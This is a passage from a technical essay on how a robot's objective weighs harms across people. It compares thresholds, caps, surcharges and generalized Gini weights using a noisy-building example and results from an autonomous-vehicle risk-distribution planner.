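The protection also applies only to a single moment. The robot's objective combines the sums over time, and at one of the simplest settings it adds them up, with less weight on later ones. If one person loses their last remaining choice for a single step and three others keep large gains for ten steps, the robot accepts the trade unless it discounts the future very heavily. This may be reasonable for a short wait, but the corollary does not give anyone a right that the robot must always respect.

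Power also differs from the loss L_i. A noisy night may ruin resident 1's sleep without reducing the number of goals resident 1 can achieve, and the noise would then not affect the objective. The objective also gives a choice between two television channels the same weight as a choice between two medical treatments, unless the two choices lead to different numbers of achievable goals later.

Nobody has yet tested how the objective trades one person's power against another's. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot with ξ = 1 in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and a goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which goal the person had. This is evidence that the measure of individual power can lead to useful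 help. But with only one person, the sum has a single term, so the experiment could not test whether the robot would sacrifice one person for others. The 2026 paper consists of proofs and analyses of simple situations, and leaves experiments to a later paper. The corollary is proven, but whether a trained robot would behave this way depends on how well it estimates each person's power.

### Ignoring small losses

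A designer who agrees with Scanlon could set the penalty to zero for any loss up to 1. No number of people losing 1 each would then outweigh one person losing 10.

This makes the penalty jump when a loss passes the threshold. If losses above 1 count in full and smaller losses don't count, ten people losing 1.01 each outweigh one person losing 10, but a billion people losing 1 each do not. The designer can remove the jump by counting only the part of each loss above 1. One loss of 10 then has the same penalty as 900 losses of 1.01, 18 losses of 1.5 or nine losses of 2.

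A more serious problem is that the rule gives small losses no penalty at all, whereas squaring still gives them a small one. The robot could take 1 unit from everyone in a city for the slightest gain in task reward. The rule also breaks weak Pareto, since it ranks an outcome where everyone loses 0.5 as no worse than one where nobody loses anything.

The rule also doesn't fully protect the worst off. In the chain of 100 steps, each well-off person loses 1 at every step. If the designer applies the threshold to people's total losses, only the first step is exempt from the penalty, and enough well-off people can outweigh the badly-off person from the second step onwards. If the designer applies it to each decision separately, all 100 steps are exempt, so each well-off person loses 100 without any penalty.

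### Making some losses infinitely costly

The designer could treat death, or any loss of 10 or more, as infinitely bad, instead of counting small losses as zero. Then no finite number of headaches would outweigh a death.

Even delivering a box carries some tiny chance of a fatal accident, so every option would have the same infinite expected penalty, and the robot could not choose between them. The designer can fix this by having the robot first minimise the expected number of people who lose 10 or more, and consider everything else only to break ties. But ties are rare, so the robot would give up its whole task, and let everyone in the city lose 9.9, to reduce one person's risk of death by one in a billion.

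According to Sakamoto, a rule that puts people below a threshold of wellbeing first in this way satisfies a strong form of protection and all the standard axioms except continuity, the condition that tiny changes don't make the ranking jump. But it violates aggregation. In the building, the robot would let nine residents lose 9.9 each to keep the tenth, who is already losing 10, from losing 10.01.

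The designer could let the robot ignore very small probabilities, but then, as with the driverless car, it would also ignore the deaths that many small risks add up to.

### Giving up the sum

Rules that are not sums of a fixed function can protect one person against a crowd of any size, but most of them violate replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues give the example of a rule that weights losses by rank, with the largest loss weighted most and each weight twice the next. In a corridor with two residents, the robot can make both lose 5, or make one lose 7 and the other nothing. The weighted totals are 2 · 5 + 5 = 15 and 2 · 7 = 14, so it chooses the unequal option. If the robot faces the same choice in two identical corridors at once, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The totals become 75 and 84, so it chooses the equal option.

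The authors think violating replication invariance could make sense, because the same inequality leaves more people badly off in a larger population, but they still find the principle compelling. For a robot, the violation means that its treatment of one corridor depends on how many other corridors the designer has listed, even if nothing that happens in one affects the others.

Weights that fall as people rank higher in wellbeing can also make a large group's losses count for almost nothing. In an example by Sakamoto, each person's weight is about 1% smaller than that of the next worse-off person, and the rule applies the weights to square roots of wellbeing. The rule prefers an outcome with a million people at 100 to one with one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and 999,000 people at 300. It therefore accepts a loss of 200 for each of 999,000 people so that one person can gain 10.

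Another approach keeps replication invariance but gives up consistency between choices. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel propose comparing options in pairs and choosing the one whose largest complaint is smaller. The number of complaints matters only in a tie, so Jones's larger complaint decides the choice however many viewers there are. Fleurbaey and colleagues test this rule with three people and three options, measuring complaints by differences in the square roots of benefits.

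| Comparison | Largest complaint against the first option | Largest complaint against the second option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 15) or (1, 0, 17) | 0.25 | 1 | (1, 1, 15) |
| (1, 0, 17) or (0, 0, 25) | 0.88 | 1 | (1, 0, 17) |
| (0, 0, 25) or (1, 1, 15) | 1 | 1.13 | (0, 0, 25) |

Every option loses to another, so a robot following this rule either never settles on one or makes a choice that depends on the order in which it considers them.

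### Choosing an exponent for a known crowd

The designer can also keep the sum and accept that its protection has a limit, as long as the robot can't reach it. The theorems cover populations of every size, but a real robot affects a limited number of people. If that number is N, a power penalty protects one person from a loss of X against everyone else's losses of x when

p > ln N / ln (X / x)

Suppose one outcome costs a single person 10, and another costs everyone a robot can affect 1 each. The summed penalty is larger for the first outcome only if its exponent is above 2 when the robot can affect 100 people, or above 8 when it can affect a hundred million. If each of the hundred million loses only 0.001, an exponent just above 2 is enough.

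High exponents have drawbacks too. At p = 8, the robot would make up to 256 people lose 5 each to spare one person a loss of 10, and small losses would add almost nothing to the penalty unless the designer added the plain sum back. The designer would also have to choose the exponent again whenever the robot started to affect many more people.

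## Caps, surcharges and rank weights

A designer can also leave each person's loss unchanged and target the concentration of harm directly. A cap forbids every option in which someone loses more than a fixed amount. A surcharge adds a fixed penalty when one person or group loses much more than the average. Rank weights multiply the largest loss by the largest weight, the next largest by a smaller one, and so on.

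| Rule | Option A: ten lose 1 | Option B: one loses 10 | Option C: one loses 9.9 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain sum | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | C |
| cap of 5 | 10 | forbidden | forbidden | A |
| surcharge of 3 for losing over 5 more than the average | 10 | 13 | 12.9 | A |
| rank weights from 1.9 down to 0.1 | 10 | 19 | 18.8 | A |

All three repairs make the robot choose option A. They differ when the robot can divide the noise freely, and when every available option is bad for someone.

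### A limit on what one person can lose

Under a cap of 5, the robot can't choose option B or C at any penalty weight, and it compares the remaining options by the plain sum. If it can divide the 10 units of noise freely, it makes about 5.05 units at resident 1's door, where each unit causes a loss of 0.99, which brings that resident's loss to the cap. Each remaining unit causes the same loss at any neighbour's door, so the robot may make all 4.95 at one of them. Two residents then have a bad night and eight hear nothing, with a total loss of 9.95.

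At the cap, the protection is absolute. If the robot has to choose between one resident losing 5.1 and all ten losing 5 each, it chooses the second option, even though the total loss is 50.

The designer also has to state which losses the cap covers. If it covers expected losses, the robot may pick one door at random and make all the noise there, because each resident's expected loss is only 1. If it applies to each night separately, resident 1 can lose 5 every night.

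Sometimes every option breaches the cap. This can't happen if the robot is free to refuse the job and the reference state is the world without the robot, because refusing then causes no loss to anyone. But a car already in heavy traffic doesn't have that option. Suppose the robot has to make 60 units of noise, either 6 at each door or all 60 at resident 1's. Both options breach a cap of 5, so the designer needs a rule for choosing between them.

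| Fallback rule | 6 units at each door | 60 units at resident 1's door | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain sum | 59.9 | 59.4 | one door |
| sum of the losses above 5 | 9.9 | 54.4 | every door |
| largest loss | 6 | 59.4 | every door |

If the robot falls back on the plain sum when no option meets the cap, the cap stops working when the harm is heaviest. Counting only the losses above 5 works better here, but the robot still concentrates the harm on resident 1 if it can divide the 60 units of noise freely. It gives each neighbour 5 units and resident 1 the remaining 15, because the neighbours' losses up to 5 are not counted and resident 1 has the thicker wall. The designer can avoid this by raising the cap to the lowest level that some option can meet, which is about 5.99 when the noise is divisible. The cap then has the same effect as minimising the largest loss.

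### The extra weight behind a cap

A cap on loss is closely related to caring coefficients. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study AI models whose decisions affect many people with different preferences. They measure each person's welfare relative to a model that decides at random, and set a floor on it, which is the same as a cap on loss. Among the models that leave nobody below the floor, they look for the one with the highest weighted sum of welfare.

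They prove that, if some model meets all the floors, the best such model also maximises an ordinary weighted sum with adjusted weights. Person n's weight increases by an amount η_n, which can be positive only if that person is exactly at the floor.

In the building, we can calculate this extra weight. With a cap of 5, the robot makes noise both at resident 1's door and at a neighbour's, so one more unit must add the same amount to the weighted total at either door:

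0.99 · (1 + η) = 1

This gives η ≈ 0.0101. The cap cuts resident 1's loss from 9.9 to 5 but corresponds to counting that resident's losses only 1% more. Lowering the cap from 5 to 4 spares resident 1 one unit of loss and adds 1.0101 units to the neighbours' losses, so the total rises by 0.0101, which equals η. If resident 1 had the much thicker wall, with a loss of 0.5 per unit, a cap of 3 would correspond to η = 1. Resident 1's losses would then count double, and each unit spared would add 2 units to the neighbours' losses.

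However, a designer can't simply replace the cap with the weight, because the weighted sum is still linear. If resident 1's weight is exactly 1/0.99, the capped division only ties with putting all of the noise at resident 1's door. At any other weight, that door gets either all of the noise or none. The theorem guarantees only that the capped division is one of the best solutions under the adjusted weights.

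Weighting residents' losses can prevent concentration only if the robot also has options between the extremes. Suppose it can only spread the noise evenly or put all of it at one of the ten doors, and every resident loses 1 per unit of noise. Putting it all at the door of the resident with the lowest weight always gives a weighted total at least as good as spreading it, so no set of weights makes the robot prefer spreading. A cap on each resident's loss can rule out all ten doors at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem because their models can mix responses in any proportion. But their floors then apply to a person's average welfare over many decisions, so someone can stay above the floor and still do very badly in a few of them.

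Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. Without floors, some people did worse than they would have under a model that answers at random, both when the model maximised total welfare and when it was trained by the usual method, which pools everyone's comparisons. Adding a floor prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. A floor of zero can always be met in this setting, because a model that answers at random gives everybody zero. They also describe floors for groups, but leave open who should set them.

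### A surcharge for singling people out

Beckers and colleagues sketch a rule that starts from the plain sum of harms and adds a penalty α if any group on a list suffers disproportionately, meaning that its average harm exceeds the population's average by more than β. A group can be a single person.

Suppose the list contains each of the ten residents, with β = 5 and α = 3. In option B the average loss is 1, and the resident who loses 10 is 9 above it, so the penalty is 10 + 3 = 13. In option C the average is 0.99 and the affected resident is 8.91 above it, so the penalty is 9.9 + 3 = 12.9. In option A nobody is above the average, so the penalty is 10.

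The penalty jumps at the threshold. If only one resident loses anything, the surcharge applies once that loss exceeds about 5.56, so increasing the loss from 5.5 to 5.6 raises the penalty from 5.5 to 8.6. When the robot can divide the noise, it stops just short of the jump, with resident 1 losing 5.99, and the remaining noise may all go to one neighbour.

α determines how much extra total loss the robot accepts to avoid singling someone out. The robot prefers option A to option C for any α above 0.1. But if the choice were between one resident losing 6.5 and ten losing 1 each, the penalties would be 9.5 and 10, and the robot would concentrate the noise on the one resident. Beckers and colleagues note that with a large enough α, the robot always chooses an option without disproportionate harm if there is one.

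A large α can also lead the robot to avoid the surcharge by making everyone else worse off. Suppose resident 1 will lose 10 whatever the robot does. If the other nine lose nothing, the penalty is 10 + α. If each of them loses 4.5, the average rises to 5.05. Resident 1 is then less than 5 above the average, so the surcharge doesn't apply and the penalty is 50.5. With α = 50, the first penalty is 60, so the robot harms all nine neighbours for no one's benefit. Parfit's levelling down objection applies here too because the threshold depends on the average, whereas a cap on each person's own loss avoids this problem.

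The designer must also list the groups in advance. If the list contains age groups and the robot puts all the noise on the third floor, the surcharge may never apply. Beckers and colleagues suggest the list could include every set of up to five people. But the average harm in a group can't exceed the harm to its worst-off member, so once every individual is on the list, adding larger groups changes nothing.

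Listing individuals can stop the surcharge from distinguishing harm concentrated on a minority from harm spread across the population. Suppose one of the two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 harms only members of a minority of 10,000. That minority's average harm is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the population, so a surcharge with β = 0.05 applies. If the other policy's victims are scattered across the population, the minority's average stays near 0.01 and there is no surcharge. But if the designer also lists individuals, the harm to each victim whose harm is certain is 0.99 above the population average, so both policies incur the surcharge and rank equally again. A separate threshold for individuals would solve this, but the definition has only one β.

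When every option triggers the surcharge, it adds the same amount to each, so the robot again chooses by the plain sum, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge. One unavoidable victim is enough to cause this, because the rule adds α only once, however many people suffer disproportionately. Suppose resident 1 is certain to lose 10, and the robot can either make one neighbour lose 8.9 or make all nine lose 1 each. With the surcharge, the penalties are 21.9 and 22, so the robot puts all the additional harm on one neighbour.

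### Weights that follow the ranking

The generalized Gini rule sorts the losses from largest to smallest and adds them with decreasing weights:

w_1 · L_(1) + w_2 · L_(2) + … + w_n · L_(n), with w_1 > w_2 > … > w_n > 0

Here L_(1) is the largest loss and L_(n) the smallest. Siddique and colleagues use the corresponding rule for returns, where the lowest return has the largest weight. Equal weights give the plain sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the maximin rule.

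Higher caring coefficients for named people are a cruder version because they aren't anonymous. Generalized Gini weights are anonymous, as *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out, and they also satisfy the strict Pigou–Dalton principle. A continuous version of the rule satisfies the principle because, as *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) explains, a transfer from a higher-ranked to a lower-ranked person raises welfare if the lower ranks have more weight.

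For ten residents, the weights of the standard Gini rule are 1.9, 1.7, 1.5 and so on down to 0.1. The weighted total equals the total loss multiplied by 1 plus the Gini coefficient. Option B has a coefficient of 0.9, so its penalty is 10 · 1.9 = 19. Option C has a penalty of 18.8. Option A has a coefficient of 0, so its penalty is 10.

When the robot can divide the noise, it equalizes everyone's losses at just under 1. Small errors about the walls no longer matter much, except near a threshold. If resident 1 lost 0.48 per unit of noise, everyone would lose about 0.90, but at 0.47 per unit, all ten units would go to resident 1, who would lose 4.7. With squared losses, the noise would shift gradually as the wall became thicker.

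The tipping point exists because the weights depend only on the order of the losses, not on the size of the gaps between them. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) describes this as the rule's distinguishing feature. If one resident has lost 10 and the next has lost 9.9, the ratio between their weights is the same as if the next had lost nothing.

As a result, the rule does little to divide one person's burden between two. Suppose the robot can split a loss of 10 equally between two residents, but doing so raises the total loss. Under the standard Gini weights, it splits the loss only if each resident loses less than about 5.28, for a total of 10.6. With squared losses, it would accept up to 7.07 each, for a total of 14.1.

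The robot's choice also depends on the length of the list. If the designer adds people who lose nothing under any option, the added people take the lowest ranks, and the weights of all ten affected residents move closer to 2. With 1,000 people on the list, the penalties are 19.90 for option A and 19.79 for option C, so the robot again chooses option C and ruins resident 1's night. The switch happens at 451 people, although 441 of them have nothing at stake. With steeper weights, the switch happens at a longer list, but such weights have the drawback shown in Sakamoto's example of a million people.

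The weights that Alamdari and colleagues suggested for considerate agents in 2024 are generalized Gini weights, but they rank people by how well off they are, so the person who loses most may not get the largest weight. If resident 1 starts 20 units better off than the neighbours, that resident is still the best off after losing 9.9 and gets a weight of 0.1. The weighted loss is then 0.99 in option C and 10 in option A, so the robot chooses C. A designer who wants to prevent heavy losses should rank people by their losses instead.

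### Dividing risk among road users

*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) presents the most developed example of these repairs. Its planner for self-driving cars combines total risk, equality, priority for the worst-off, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk.

At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path it estimates the risk R_i to every road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass and the angle and place of impact. It ignores age and gender. The planner then calculates a risk cost for each path:

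w_B · (average risk) + w_E · (average difference in risk between two road users) + w_M · (largest possible harm)^γ − (w_B / n) · (r_1·R_1 + … + r_n·R_n)

The last term gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Each r_i is below 1, so the planner never gains from increasing a rule-breaker's risk. The largest-harm term does not depend on how likely the collision is, and γ scales it to match the others.

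The cap, a maximum acceptable risk, works separately. If at least one path stays below it, the planner must choose among such paths, balancing risk against speed and comfort. If every path exceeds it, the planner chooses by risk cost alone. This fallback is better than returning to the plain sum, because the risk cost still includes the terms for equality and the worst-off.

The preprint by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) used equal weights. For a later version, Geisslinger asked people to choose between ways of distributing risk between two strangers (*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were in their twenties.

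We can apply these weights to the building by treating a loss of 10 as a harm of 1 and setting γ = 1. If we leave out responsibility, the risk cost is 0.09 for option A, 0.43 for option B and 0.42 for option C, so the robot would spread the noise. Most of the difference comes from the worst-off term.

The dissertation tested six planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them designed to be dangerous. The table shows the total harm from collisions when no maximum acceptable risk was set. The column for other road users also includes pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

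| Planner | Its own car | Other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| all three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| own car's risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| no risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

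The combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with a planner that considers only its own car's risk. But minimising total risk achieved nearly all of that reduction. Adding the terms for equality and the worst-off lowered this harm by only another 0.08 and raised the total by 0.31. Differences this small may be due to chance, since they depend on a limited number of collisions.

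The equality term on its own protected vulnerable road users best, but left the car's occupants much worse off. It also has the levelling-down flaw. In one of Geisslinger's examples, it rates certain maximum harm to two people as better than a 10% chance of slight harm to one. The worst-off term on its own did badly for everyone, probably because it ignores how likely each harm is and so avoids unlikely severe crashes in exchange for much likelier ones.

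The cap made a larger difference. Adding it to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 14.13 at a maximum acceptable risk of one in a thousand, and to 12.00 at one in 100,000. At one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulated traffic, which follows fixed paths and doesn't brake for a car that slows down or stops. The cap hardly changed how the harm was divided between the groups, so its benefit came from less dangerous driving overall.

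These results show little about how harm is concentrated on individuals, because they add up harm across thousands of situations. A planner could protect cyclists as a group and still put nearly all the risk in one situation on a single cyclist. The fixed traffic also made it impossible to test the responsibility term. When the 2023 paper came out, the planner had run only in simulation. The researchers' university in Munich announced plans to test it on the road with a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

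Later work has taken up different parts of the planner. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalises a driving agent during training for large differences in risk, to discourage policies that lower total risk by putting much more of it on a few individuals. This comes closest to the robot in the building, since the agent learns its behaviour from the penalty.

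Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, instead argue that the 2023 planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view, although a driver with the car in a blind spot faces a different risk from the same manoeuvre. They also cite other critics' objection that some of the planner's principles can conflict. Their planner estimates the risk from both sides of each possible collision and averages the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, this made the car's risk cost 7.5 to 8.7% higher than using only the car's perspective, and the cost for each of the others 8.4 to 22.3% lower. A planner that used only the others' perspectives did worst overall, because it put too much risk on the car. The averaged cost is still linear in each road user's risk, with no cap, surcharge or rank weight, so it can concentrate risk as the summed penalty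 does.
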